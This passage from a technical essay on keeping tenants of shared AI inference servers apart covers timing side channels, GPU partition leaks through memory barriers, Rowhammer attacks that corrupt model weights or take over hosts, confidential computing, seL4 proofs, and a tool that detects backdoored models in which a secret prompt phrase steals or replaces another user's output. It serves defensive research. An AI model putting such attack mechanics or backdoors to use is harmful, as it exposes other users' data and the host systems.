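Tenants could share weight reads without revealing their activity if each had a reserved place in every batch instead of a slot in time. In an illustrative calculation, the GPU from the earlier example has 288 gigabytes of memory. The weights take up 140 gigabytes, which leaves room for 140 places of 1 gigabyte each and 8 gigabytes of working space. Each decode step reads the weights and all 140 places once, a total of 280 gigabytes, which takes 14 milliseconds at 20,000 gigabytes per second. Dummy work fills the empty places, so the step takes just as long when only one tenant is active.

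| Arrangement | Tenants per GPU | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU per tenant | 1 | 7 ms |
| Ten fixed time slots | 10 | 70 ms |
| Fixed places in every batch | 140 | 14 ms |
| Sharing on demand, each tenant active a fifth of the time | up to 700 | up to 14 ms |

Fixed places reduce capacity far less than time slots do, but they still serve only a fifth as many tenants as sharing on demand. In practice the gap would be somewhat smaller, because a provider that shares on demand needs spare capacity for busy moments.

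This arrangement is consistent with the theorem that any visible benefit is a signal, because the benefit tenants get from sharing the cost of the weights is the same whatever the other tenants do.

Long texts make fixed places less attractive than the table suggests. Attention takes longer for longer texts, so the server must always give each place the time needed for the longest text it may hold. Each place also needs a fixed allowance for prefill. With an allowance of 14 prompt tokens per place, a step processes 1,960 prompt tokens, close to vLLM's default limit of 2,048 on some GPUs. The clerk's 3,000-token letter would then need 215 steps, or at least three seconds, even on a quiet server, while an ordinary scheduler could process it in two steps. The list of tenants must also stay fixed, or change only on dates that do not depend on traffic.

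Mixture-of-experts models would break this design, because the tokens in a batch determine which experts' weights the GPU has to read. A dummy token may need different experts from a real one, and two real texts may also need different experts from each other. When Sun and Xiao tested Isonomy's stand-ins on Qwen3-30B at light load, the dummy work had the right shape, but an observer could still detect cache hits with an advantage of 0.71 to 0.87. The advantage fell to 0.034 or less when the dummy tokens repeated the text whose work the engine had skipped. That fix works for a cache hit because the engine has the text, but it cannot hide whether a tenant is present, because an absent tenant has sent no text to copy. For these models, every step would have to last as long as the slowest possible combination of texts requires. Such effects are much smaller in dense models, which use all their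 weights for every token.

### Older defences against timing leaks

Designers of earlier shared computers wanted to avoid idle slots, so most of their defences accept some leakage. Fuzzy time, which Hu built into Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX security kernel, makes all the clocks a program can use inaccurate. According to Gray, the kernel collects all events that could serve as a clock, such as signals from the disk, and delivers them together at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds. It also rounds the time of day to a tenth of a second.

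After this change, Hu measured less than 10 bits per second on the bus channel, and the change used only 5 to 6% of processor time on benchmarks. Gray objected that this figure came from testing one attack, which doesn't rule out a faster one. Trostle then modelled such a system in *Modelling a Fuzzy Time System* (1993) and predicted a covert channel of about 50 bits per second.

An AI provider could not use fuzzy time in this form, because it relies on the observer being a program inside the machine, where the kernel controls every clock. The programmer times answers with a clock at home, so the provider can only add random delays to the answers, and the earlier results show how much delay is needed.

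Predictive mitigation releases answers on a schedule. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) introduced it as a general method that keeps leakage below any chosen limit but slows the system. *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels in Interactive Systems* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers) extended it to services that answer requests. The system uses public information, such as the type of request, to predict how long a request will take, and holds the answer until that time has passed. If the answer isn't ready by then, the system switches to a slower schedule, for example by doubling the predicted duration. Information leaks mainly through these failed predictions, and each failure makes the next one less likely.

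Zhang and colleagues tested this on web pages. With requests grouped by server and file type, pages took about 30% longer to load, and 100,000 requests could leak at most 850 bits. That limit would protect most of a large file, but 850 bits is enough to reveal a name and a diagnosis.

Sun and Xiao therefore looked at what the method guarantees for a single yes-or-no question about the cache. On an idle server, the method could keep the advantage below 0.1 for texts of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, but even with a cache hit, answers then came an average of 10 to 12 milliseconds later than with separate caches. With other customers' traffic, the method could guarantee an advantage of 0.1 in only two of eight cases, and answers came more than half a second later.

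*Mitigating Access-Driven Timing Channels in Clouds using StopWatch* (Li, Gao and Reiter, 2013) describes a system that compares timings on several machines instead of predicting them. StopWatch is designed for clouds that run customers' virtual machines (complete simulated computers). The cloud runs three copies of each virtual machine on different physical machines, placed so that no other virtual machine shares a physical machine with more than one copy. The cloud releases a message only when the second of the three copies has sent it.

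Inside the cloud, each copy's clock counts the instructions it has executed, and each incoming message arrives at the middle of three proposed times, one from each copy. The victim can share a machine with at most one of the attacker's copies, so it can affect only one of the three times. The middle time therefore either comes from an unaffected copy or lies between the times of the two unaffected copies.

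StopWatch weakens the leak but doesn't remove it, because the victim can still influence which time is the median. In a test where the victim continuously served a file, the attacker needed about ten times more observations to detect the victim with StopWatch than without it. StopWatch also made network services take up to 2.8 times as long, and computations up to 2.3 times as long.

StopWatch can still use machines more efficiently than giving each customer a separate one. A hundred machines that each hold nine virtual machines can serve at most 300 customers with three copies each, compared with 100 customers on separate machines. For an AI service, however, running every request three times would cost more than a shared cache saves. If the provider only simulated the copies, it would face the same problems with exact timing as in lockstep.

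### A machine for each tenant

If a tenant has its own machine, no other tenant's requests can delay its answers, so the provider needs no replica, padding or dummy places. In the table above, this takes one GPU per tenant instead of one for every 140 tenants. That is expensive for the clerk, but not for a company large enough to fill its own batches.

Lee, Drean and colleagues (2025) designed *IOValve* for customers who each have a whole machine, because they considered leaks inside a shared processor too hard to eliminate. Untrusted software on a customer's machine might still send secrets to an outside listener by varying its network traffic, so all traffic passes through a network card with its own processor, which the untrusted software can't control. The card puts network traffic, rather than GPU work, on a fixed schedule. It sends encrypted packets of a fixed size at fixed intervals,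 and fills them with dummy data when there is nothing to send.

The slowdown was small. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, took 2.1 to 4.1% longer with two versions of Llama 3, and the highest throughput for answering prompts in bulk fell by 1.4%. Such jobs exchange data between machines in a regular pattern, so they need little padding. A chat service with irregular traffic would probably need more. Lee and colleagues assume that the cloud provider's hardware is trustworthy and that only one tenant uses each network card. Their figures exclude the cost of reserving whole machines.

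Separate machines hide other tenants' activity completely only if the provider assigns the machines in advance. If customers request machines when they need them, a refusal reveals that others have taken the rest. Requests must also reach the machines without passing through a shared queue or a gateway that keeps a common record of failures. If the gateway is shared, one tenant's traffic can still delay another's, even when each has reserved machines.

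## Does the hardware keep users of one GPU apart?

A separate GPU for every tenant is expensive, so chip makers also offer GPUs whose hardware can keep several customers' programs apart. But the hardware can only separate programs, and the clerk's letter and the programmer's question normally go through the same serving engine, which runs as a single program on the GPU. To separate them in hardware, the provider would have to run two engines, each with its own batches and its own copy of the model's weights.

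### Three ways to share a GPU

By default, programs on an Nvidia GPU take turns, as Kim, Lim and colleagues explain in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*. A hardware scheduler cycles through the programs that have work to do and gives each a time slice, during which that program has all the processors. If it needs only a few of them, the rest stay idle. Nvidia's Multi-Process Service, or MPS, reduces this waste by running kernels from several programs at the same time, but those programs then compete directly for caches and memory.

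Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which Nvidia introduced with the A100 in 2020, divides the chip itself into as many as four or seven partitions, depending on the GPU model. According to *Behind Bars*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper by Gu, Levine and colleagues, each partition gets its own multiprocessors, part of the L2 cache, memory controllers, memory channels, and ports on the switch that connects the processors to memory.

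| | Taking turns | MPS | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | All, in turn | Shared | Separate |
| L2 cache | Shared | Shared | Separate, with exceptions described below |
| Address-translation buffers | Shared | Shared | Shared on the A100's generation |
| Memory controllers and channels | Shared | Shared | Separate |
| Link to the host computer | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Power supply and clock | Shared | Shared | Shared |

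MIG is a poor fit for large models. Splitting the 288-gigabyte GPU from the earlier examples into seven equal partitions would give each about 41 gigabytes, far too little for a model with 140 gigabytes of weights. A model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each would fit, but the GPU would have to store seven copies of it. Each partition would also have to read its own copy at every step, so one read of the weights could no longer serve all the tenants. Gu and colleagues expect people to use MIG mainly for lightly loaded services that often process one request at a time.

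The attacks on these arrangements also need more access than the programmer has had so far, because the attacker must run their own code on the GPU. Customers who rent part of a GPU can do this, but those who only send prompts normally can't.

### The length of a turn

A time slice has a maximum length, but it can be shorter if a program has little work to do. Kim and colleagues used this to measure another program's activity. Their attack program runs one thread that counts for slightly longer than the maximum slice, so the GPU interrupts it once, runs the other program for one slice, and then lets the count finish. If the count takes 2.5 milliseconds on an idle GPU and 3.9 milliseconds when the other program is also running, the other program's slice lasted 1.4 milliseconds. Repeating the measurement produces a record of the other program's GPU use.

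A classifier could identify from such records which of 20 image models the other program was training. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false identifications, was 94.4%. Running other programs in the background lowered the score to 86% when their number stayed constant, and to as little as 50% when it varied a lot. The classifier could also identify which of 200 popular websites a user had opened in Chrome, with 92% accuracy under the default scheduling and 94% with MPS on.

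The counting thread uses almost no memory or cache, so dividing the caches between programs would not stop this attack. The fixed time slots described in the previous section would stop it, if the GPU kept to them even when a program had nothing to do. The GPU would then sit idle during that program's slots.

### What the first partitions left shared

GPU programs use virtual addresses, which the hardware translates into physical locations in memory. The hardware keeps recent translations in a small cache called a translation lookaside buffer, or TLB. In *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023), Zhang, Allen and colleagues found that MIG did not divide the TLB between partitions on Nvidia's Ampere GPUs, such as the A100. A program in one partition could fill the TLB with its own entries and detect when a program in another partition displaced them.

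That was enough to identify which image-recognition model the neighbour was using, but only while the neighbour was loading it. Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia says it has fixed this leak in its next generation of GPUs, Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200.

The partitions also share the PCIe bus, the link between the GPU and the host computer. Researchers have attacked it too, by creating traffic on the bus and measuring delays. Gu and colleagues point out that these attacks need a victim program that moves a lot of data, such as one that trains a model or whose model does not fit into GPU memory. Once a model is in GPU memory, answering prompts produces little traffic on the bus.

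### Memory barriers that cross partitions

Gu and colleagues looked for a leak in the L2 cache, which MIG does divide. On an H100, they confirmed that ordinary reads and writes in one partition never pushed another partition's data out of the cache. But they found another effect, caused by instructions called memory barriers.

A barrier makes a thread finish its earlier memory operations before it starts later ones. Programs need barriers because thousands of threads run at once, and one thread must not read a number before another has finished writing it. A barrier in one partition should not affect any other partition.

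To test this, Gu and colleagues ran a program in one partition that did nothing but count, and used Nvidia's profiler to record its cache requests. The profiler recorded about 2,000 requests with no other program running, and about 43,000 when a program in a second partition kept launching kernels. Almost all the additional requests were barriers. Gu and colleagues think that each kernel launch issues barriers, and that the chip carries them out in every partition's cache.

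An attacker usually can't use the profiler, because it needs special privileges, but barriers also slow reads from memory in other partitions. When a neighbour launched kernels, ordinary reads took 0.6% longer on average, which is less than their usual variation. Gu and colleagues then found a read instruction in Nvidia's software, LD.STRONG.GPU, whose timing varies much less. Its slowdown of 0.7%, or about 11 clock cycles out of nearly 1,600, was clearly visible in single measurements.

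They first used the effect as a covert channel. The sender launches kernels to send a 1 and stays idle to send a 0, while the receiver in another partition times its reads. If a fraction e of the bits arrives wrong, the capacity is

capacity = sending rate × (1 − H(e)), with H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

If one bit in ten is wrong, for instance, the capacity is about half the sending rate. The capacity peaked at 1,570 bits per second, more than 15 times the Orange Book's upper limit of 100 bits per second. Beyond that peak, sending faster caused so many more errors that the capacity fell. Other programs launching kernels interfered with the signal, but with two of them running, the best capacity was still 770 to 930 bits per second.

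The effect also works as a side channel, because language models launch kernels constantly. One run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model, launched about 19,000. If the clinic ran a model in one partition, a neighbour could learn several things from the pattern:

- **Which model it is.** A classifier identified the right one among 20 language models with an average F1 score of 94.3%, from recordings of three seconds each.
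- **How long the answer is.** Decode launches kernels more densely than prefill, so the two phases look different in the recording. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens from GPT-Neo, the length of the decode phase gave the exact number of tokens 97.4% of the time.
- **Roughly how long the prompt is.** The length of the prefill phase shows this for some models, but for Llama 3.2 1B that phase is too short to measure well.

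A long prompt with a short answer suggests a summary, so the neighbour could guess what the clerk was doing but could not read the letter. These results also assume that the engine processes one request at a time. If it processes several together, the neighbour can see when each answer ends but can't tell which prompt it belongs to.

The attacks worked in the same way on an H200. On two Ampere GPUs, the A30 and the A100, barriers still crossed the partitions, but launching a kernel did not issue any. The attacks on language models therefore failed there, but a covert channel still worked because a sender can issue barriers directly. Changing the version of Nvidia's driver or programming tools made no difference.

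Gu and colleagues also found one case in which a program did remove its neighbours' data from the cache. When a program in any partition ends and the driver clears away the program's working environment, the GPU empties the L2 cache of all partitions. They consider this hard to exploit because it happens rarely, but it still violates noninterference, since a tenant can notice that another tenant's program has ended.

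The researchers reported the barrier leak to Nvidia in June 2025. Nvidia gave no details of any repair for Hopper GPUs but said that its newer Blackwell GPUs isolate partitions better, which weakens the signal relative to the noise. The isolation is still only statistical. Tenants can protect themselves by issuing random barriers, but barriers slow programs in their own partition much more than programs in neighboring partitions. Tenants can also combine many short kernels into a few long ones, which takes a lot of engineering work.

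### Power and clock speed

MIG does not assign each partition its own share of electrical power or its own clock. A GPU adjusts its clock speed to stay within power and temperature limits, so heavy work in one partition could slow the clock for all of them, much as an idle spell sped up the GPU in Sun and Xiao's tests. If a busy neighbour lowered the clock speed by 1%, a 20-millisecond step limited by arithmetic speed would take about 0.2 milliseconds longer. A tenant could detect that delay by averaging over enough steps.

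The operator can limit this by fixing the clock at a speed the chip can sustain when every partition is fully busy. Tenants then lose the higher speed they could have had in quiet periods.

### Changing another program's memory

Noninterference also requires that one tenant cannot change what another receives. A model's weights normally stay constant while a service runs, but an attacker without permission to write to them can still alter them using a technique called Rowhammer.

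Computers and GPUs store most of their data in DRAM, where each bit is an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells form rows. The charges leak away, so the chip has to refresh every row regularly. In GDDR6, a type of memory common on workstation GPUs, it does this every 32 milliseconds. Reading one row over and over makes cells in the neighbouring rows leak faster. If a cell loses enough charge before the next refresh, its bit flips.

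Researchers had known of this effect in ordinary computer memory for about ten years when a University of Toronto group reported the first such flips on a GPU in *GPUHammer* (2025). The attack severely reduced the accuracy of AI models, which a single flip can do if it changes a weight by a large factor. In the 16-bit format FP16, for example, flipping the first bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into 32,768. If the clerk and the programmer used a model damaged this way, both could get useless answers.

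Nvidia responded by advising customers to turn on error-correcting memory (ECC), The Hacker News (2025) reported. ECC stores extra bits with the data that the GPU can use to detect and repair bit flips.

In 2026 researchers targeted something more powerful, the page tables that determine which physical memory each program may use. A bit flip in a page table can give a program access to memory that belongs to others. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes two such attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge. Both gained access to all of the GPU's memory and, through it, to the host computer's memory. GeForge also let the attacker run any command on the host.

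These two attacks required the host's IOMMU to be off. The IOMMU restricts which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack that took over the host with the IOMMU on.

All these attacks produced few flips, and ECC could correct isolated ones. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then produced far more in *GPUThor*. The comparison below is for the same type of card, an Nvidia RTX A6000 without ECC.

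| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 |

The earlier attacks were weak because of a defence inside the memory chips, which detects rows that a program reads unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. Attackers evade it by also reading many decoy rows, but the earlier attacks read the decoys about as often as the rows that caused the damage, which used up much of the time between refreshes.

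GPUThor reads the damaging rows far more often than the decoys. This is difficult on a GPU because the hardware merges repeated reads of the same row into one. Lin and colleagues found that it does not merge reads that come from different groups of threads and go to different parts of the row. They also found that the defence acts only about once in 72 refresh intervals, not in every interval as earlier attackers had assumed. Their pattern therefore covers up to six intervals, reading the damaging rows heavily in the first five and only decoys in the last, so that the defence protects the wrong rows.

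Together, these methods raised the rate of damaging reads to 6.6 times that of GPUHammer. On the A6000 without ECC, the time needed to take over the host fell from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes.

### What became of error correction

ECC on these cards uses one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. It can correct one flipped bit per group and detect two. Three flips can produce the same check result as a single flip, in which case ECC changes a fourth bit and reports a successful repair.

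Because GPUThor causes so many flips, some fall into the same group. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues found 387 groups with two flips and two groups with three flips, across four types of card. They could turn ECC on only for the A6000, because the other cards belonged to a cloud company that did not allow it. On the A6000, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one that ECC silently made worse.

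On these cards, a detected error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it. Lin and colleagues caused about one such error per hour. With a typical recovery time of 18 minutes, they estimate that an attacker could keep a machine out of service for about five and a half hours a day. After nine such errors in one section of memory, which took less than 18 hours, the card reported itself as defective.

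ECC did not prevent a takeover either. The silent error changed a page table without stopping the attacker's program, which could then take over the host even with the IOMMU on. Detected errors also allowed a takeover if the IOMMU was off, because the GPU lets programs run for another 10 milliseconds after it detects an error, and the attack needed less than one. Preparing the attack took four days, and Lin and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the GPU to itself. The result therefore shows that ECC does not protect the host, but it does not show how easily a tenant could target a neighbour's data.

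ECC even created a small side channel. Any user can read the number of corrected errors. A kernel also took 7.6 milliseconds instead of 4.5 when the GPU corrected an error, and Lin and colleagues used this delay to find where bits had flipped.

ECC still makes attacks much harder, and Nvidia continues to recommend it. In a notice of 21 August, Nvidia told customers to use ECC together with the IOMMU, watch for unusual numbers of errors and restrict untrusted programs, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026). OSG (2026), which advises research institutions on shared computing, warned that a new driver would not fully solve the problem. A full fix needs different hardware, such as stronger error correction or memory that counts how often a program activates each row.

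The large AI services have less reason to worry, because they mostly use GPUs with another type of memory, HBM. Lin and colleagues caused no flips on the HBM cards they tested, and *GPUHammer* had reported none on the A100. HBM may still be vulnerable to a better attack, and Lin and colleagues warn that error correction on server GPUs has the same weakness when three bits flip. On the newer server GPUs, though, a detected error stops only the program it affects.

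MIG gives each partition its own memory channels, so tenants never have data in neighbouring rows. *GPUHammer* concludes that this prevents its attack on other tenants. MIG therefore protects well against this kind of tampering, even though it lets barriers through.

### What confidential computing protects

Confidential computing is meant for customers who distrust the provider as well as the other tenants. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how it works for AI services. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that even the operating system can't read. Data stay encrypted until they reach this environment, and debugging tools don't work inside it.

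Before sending a letter, the clerk's computer can request an attestation. The attestation identifies the exact software in the protected environment and is signed with a key built into the hardware. The clerk's computer then encrypts the letter so that only that software can read it.

This protects the letter from the provider's staff and from anyone who breaks into the rest of the machine. It does not separate the clerk from the programmer if both use the same engine. The engine decrypts both texts and puts them into one batch, and the long letter still delays the short question because the GPU has to do as much work on the letter as it would without encryption.

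Attestation doesn't remove the delay either, because it only proves which program is running. An ordinary engine that serves requests in order of arrival can be attested and still leak through its scheduler. If a provider did build an engine that met the standard, attestation would let tenants check that the provider was using it, with batch-invariant kernels and separate caches.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the protected environment, and they list side channels in both the processor and the AI chip among the remaining risks. They also quote the industry's stated goal of making attacks impractical or not worth the cost, which is a weaker standard than noninterference.

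According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's white paper on confidential computing for its H100 describes cache attacks as mitigated and lists MIG as a supported configuration, so that several protected environments could share a GPU. The barrier leak casts doubt on this, because turning off the profiler, as confidential computing does, would not stop an attacker who only times memory reads.

Gu and colleagues could not test the combination because Nvidia had not yet released the driver for it. Without MIG, each protected environment gets at least one whole GPU, so tenants don't share a chip.

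### Chips with planned timing

A GPU's timing is hard to predict because its caches, schedulers and memory controllers determine the order of work while a program runs. In the first AI chip from the company Groq, the compiler, which translates a model into instructions for the chip, instead sets in advance the clock cycle in which each instruction runs and each number moves. The chip also has no caches, so the operator can know exactly how long a calculation will take before it starts.

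Such a chip would remove the need for padding in Sun and Xiao's lockstep design. The provider could hide a cache hit without lengthening the steps, because the compiler supplies the exact duration of a skipped step.

However, if the clerk's letter makes a batch larger and the programmer's answer later, one user still affects another, even if the provider could have calculated the exact time. So the provider would still need fixed places in every batch. A chip with planned timing suits that design well, because every such batch can follow the same plan.

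Cost is another obstacle. Groq's first chip has only about 230 megabytes of memory, all on the chip, so a model with 140 gigabytes of weights needs more than 600 chips. Few tenants could pay for such a system alone, so sharing matters even more than it does on GPUs.

These advantages follow from the chip's design, but a provider would still have to confirm them by measuring a complete service. An ordinary computer receives the requests and sends the answers, so its timer could still release the answers late by an amount that reveals information, as in Sun and Xiao's test of lockstep.

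## Can noninterference be proved for an inference service?

Tests can find leaks but cannot show that none remain, so a provider that wanted to claim noninterference would need a proof. The survey *Formalization of security* (2026) lists such proofs for other kinds of shared system, including a simple kernel for Arm processors, an experimental computer architecture called SAFE and the seL4 microkernel. Researchers checked each proof with a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every logical step is valid.

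The seL4 proof is the closest to what an AI provider would need. It covers the actual code of a kernel that can run programs for people who do not trust each other.

### The seL4 proof

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory and which program runs. A separation kernel divides one computer into partitions and lets information pass between them only by routes that its configuration permits. This implements Rushby's idea that each user of a shared machine should see only what they could have seen on a machine of their own. The programs inside the partitions may be malicious, so the security of the whole computer depends on the kernel and the hardware.

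Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4*, proved that the 8,830 lines of C code in the seL4 kernel keep partitions apart in this way. For partitions with no permitted route between them, the theorem has a simple form. Write s ~ t if the contents of the programmer's partition and the scheduler's records are the same in states s and t. The clerk's partition may hold completely different data in the two states. Let after(s, n) be the state that follows s after n steps. Then

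if s ~ t, then after(s, n) ~ after(t, n), for every n.

This condition, called nonleakage, differs slightly from the 1982 definition because it doesn't delete the clerk's commands. The programmer may know that the clerk's partition has run, since everyone may know the schedule, but cannot learn what it did.

The proof builds on an earlier project, which showed that the kernel's C code refines an abstract specification, meaning that the code never does anything the specification doesn't allow. Murray and colleagues used unwinding conditions to prove nonleakage for the specification, then carried the result over to the code. As Clarkson and Schneider's example showed, code can follow a secure-looking specification and still leak if the specification leaves it a choice. Murray and colleagues therefore rewrote the specification so that it left no choice whose outcome a user could see.

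The theorem holds only under certain conditions:

- The kernel gives the partitions turns of fixed length in a fixed order.
- Only the timer may interrupt a running program. Programs have to keep asking other devices whether they have new data.
- No device reads or writes memory on its own, which engineers call direct memory access.
- The computer has a single processor.
- Whoever sets up the partitions does so correctly, and the compiler, the boot code, 450 lines of assembly code and the hardware all work as specified.

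The work also exposed leaks that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. One arose because the kernel deletes an object when its last reference disappears, so a partition that deleted its own reference could find out whether another partition still held one. Murray and colleagues closed this channel by requiring the initial configuration to keep a spare copy of every such reference where no partition can delete it.

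The theorem does not cover timing. The model's only clock is the timer tick, so the model leaves out delays from shared caches. A partition can also delay the next one by starting a system call just before its own turn ends. In 2013 Murray and colleagues thought that timing channels could not be completely prevented on ordinary hardware, and that one could only reduce their capacity.

These conditions also exclude a typical AI server. Its host has many processor cores, and its GPU normally exchanges data with the host through direct memory access. Murray and colleagues suggested that an IOMMU might eventually let them relax the rule on devices.

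### Time protection

An operating system already prevents one program from reading another's memory. Ge, Chothia and colleagues argued in *Time Protection* (2018) that the operating system should also prevent one program from affecting another's speed, and they built this protection into an experimental version of the seL4 kernel. The kernel either gives each partition its own part of a hardware resource or resets the resource before the next partition's turn.

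Large caches can be divided by a technique called page colouring. A cache has room for each piece of memory in only a few places, known as ways, and the memory address determines where these are. The kernel can group pages of memory so that different groups, or colours, never compete for the same places. The number of colours is

cache size ÷ (number of ways × page size).

One of the Arm chips that Ge and colleagues tested has a 1,024-kilobyte cache with 16 ways. With 4-kilobyte pages, this cache has 16 colours, so two partitions could have eight each. The smallest data cache on their Intel chip holds 32 kilobytes and has eight ways, so it has only one colour. The kernel can't divide a cache with one colour, so it has to empty the cache between turns.

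Emptying the cache creates another problem, because the time this takes depends on how much changed data the processor has to write back to memory. At the end of each turn, the kernel therefore performs these steps:

1. It blocks the old partition's device interrupts.
2. It switches to the next partition's own copy of the kernel.
3. It resets the caches and other records of recent activity inside the processor core.
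4. It loads the small amount of kernel data that all partitions still share, always in the same way.
5. It waits until a fixed time has passed since the timer interrupt, long enough for the slowest possible switch.

When two programs on the Intel chip shared a kernel, they could communicate at 395 bits per second through the traces it left in the cache, even though the programs themselves used different colours. Separate kernel copies cut the information per signal from 0.79 bits to 0.0006. Resetting all the caches took 520 microseconds, but resetting only the smallest took about 27, a small fraction of a turn that lasts 10 milliseconds or more.

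Not every channel closed. A channel through the Intel chip's second-level cache still carried 0.05 bits per signal, down from 2.7.

### Hardware that the proof can rely on

Sison (2026) explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the Intel and Arm chips lacked an instruction to reset some of the records inside a core, and hardware support for waiting until a fixed time. The kernel sometimes had to push out old data by loading other data over it. Proving that this works requires knowing exactly how the chip chooses what to replace, which manufacturers don't normally publish.

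Researchers at ETH Zurich added a suitable instruction, fence.t, to a processor core based on RISC-V, an openly published instruction set. The instruction resets everything inside the core and then waits until a set time. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) reports that fence.t increased the core's size by only 0.4% and took no longer than emptying the data cache. A newer RISC-V platform, Cheshire, also has a large cache that the kernel can divide into partitions of different sizes and empty one at a time.

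The *Time Protection* project page of Trustworthy Systems, the UNSW Sydney group that leads this work, describes complete time protection as impossible on present hardware. The group's partner PlanV is to verify that the circuits for fence.t match the instruction's specification. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) argued that time protection could be proved at the operating-system level for any hardware that met a suitable contract.

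Buckley and colleagues turned that idea into a theorem. The main obstacle was that a processor can reorder its memory accesses in ways that no public document describes, so nobody can write down the exact sequence. They replaced the sequence with a set of "touched addresses", which contains every address the kernel might use during a partition's turn. If this set stays within the partition's own memory, the proof covers every possible order.

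Under the theorem, if a kernel keeps to these sets and switches partitions correctly, and the hardware satisfies its contract, then the hardware state that a running partition can observe contains no secrets from other partitions. The researchers still have to prove that seL4 meets the first condition.

Sison (2026) reported the latest progress in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, presented at a conference in September. In the first approach, the model of the kernel recorded each address as the kernel used it. This broke many existing proofs, which relied on reads changing nothing, because every read now changed the record. After the team had repaired some of the breakages, more than 685 remained. The new approach defines the set of addresses in advance and proves that the kernel never holds a reference to anything outside it. In September, the team was still working on this proof for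 the abstract model and had not completed the one for the C code.

Even a finished proof would have a narrow scope. Buckley and colleagues assume a single core that runs one partition at a time, and they leave out main-memory controllers and the links between cores. A GPU has many processors that compete for these resources at once.

Colouring also prevents partitions from sharing memory. Ge and colleagues note that even sharing read-only program code can leak information, because one program can time its reads to learn which code another has just used. If each tenant had such a partition, each would need its own copy of the model's weights and its own turns on the hardware, which is the inefficient arrangement with fixed time slots. A proof for tenants who share a batch has to show that their data stay separate within a single calculation.

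### Following the data through a model

*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that can prove noninterference for the model itself. It is designed to catch models that someone has deliberately altered. If an attacker's prompt begins with a secret phrase, such a model can copy another user's output into the attacker's answer or replace that user's output. In Gemma 2B, a small Google model, both attacks together added only 19 operations to more than 4,000, and 8 kilobytes to a 5.7-gigabyte file. Ordinary tests would miss these changes unless a test prompt happened to contain the phrase.

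The tool, called the Batch Isolation Checker, reads a model stored in the ONNX format, which describes the calculation as a graph of operations. It works in three stages:

1. It gives every number in a user's input that user's label. The weights get a neutral label because they belong to nobody.
2. It goes through the graph and works out the labels of each operation's results from the labels of its inputs.
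3. It compares the labels on the outputs with the expected ones. If the programmer's output carries any label but the programmer's, the model fails.

A large batch could involve hundreds of labels for each number. The checker saves memory by numbering the users and storing only the lowest and highest label that could have influenced a value. When an operation combines values with labels (a, b) and (c, d), the result gets

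(min(a, c), max(b, d)).

The value depends on one user if the two numbers are equal, and may depend on several if they differ. Later operations can only lower the first number or raise the second, so once the numbers differ, they can never become equal again. A separate marker identifies random values, because the checker must allow for every value they could take.

Suppose the clerk is user 1 and the programmer is user 2, and each has a row of two numbers in the batch. One version of a model subtracts each row's largest number from that row. Another subtracts the largest number in the whole batch from every row.

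| | Clerk's row | Programmer's row |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 4 and 9 | 3 and 5 |
| Labels | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| After subtracting the row's maximum | −5 and 0 | −2 and 0 |
| Labels | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| After subtracting the batch's maximum | −5 and 0 | −6 and −4 |
| Labels | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |

The row-wise version passes. In the other version, the maximum could come from either user, so it gets the label (1, 2), and so does every number the model subtracts it from. The programmer's output should have the label (2, 2), so the model fails.

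The labels don't depend on the numbers in the batch, so one pass through the graph covers every input of that size. If the programmer's row contained a 12, the clerk's numbers would not affect the maximum in that run, but the checker would still reject the model because they could affect it in another.

This caution can also produce false alarms. Suppose a model subtracts one of the clerk's whole numbers from itself and adds the result to one of the programmer's. The model has added zero, so the clerk has no influence, but the label becomes (1, 2). Models with experts might cause a more practical false alarm. Many engines sort the tokens in a batch by expert and later return them to their rows. The place of the programmer's token in the sorted list depends on everyone's tokens, so the checker would probably reject the model even if the final answers were independent.

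### The survey of published models

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from the ONNX collection on Hugging Face. It proved that 361 of them keep users in a batch apart and found that 269 do not. It reached neither result for the other 1,050, for reasons such as the file being invalid, having no batch, or using an operation for which the checker had no rule.

All 269 leaks came from one operation, DynamicQuantizeLinear, in models nobody had tampered with. Küchler and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, but these findings reflect a real dependence between users, because the operation sets the scale for eight-bit numbers from the minimum and maximum across everyone's data in the batch. The effect on a particular answer may be small or zero.

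Of the 630 models that got a result, 43% leaked. This percentage is not an estimate for commercial services, because Küchler and colleagues deliberately included eight-bit versions of the models, and large providers mostly use other engines and formats.

Each check took less than 30 minutes on a server with 32 virtual processors. But a check is valid only for one input size, and an attacker could build a backdoor that works only at another size. Küchler and colleagues therefore advise providers to check every size they use.

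A language-model server could need many of these checks. If each step may process any number of tokens from 1 to 2,048, there are 2,048 sizes to check, even before counting the ways to divide the tokens among requests. At half an hour each, checking them one after another would take about six weeks. Fixed places in every batch would help here too, because a server whose batches always have the same shape needs only one check.

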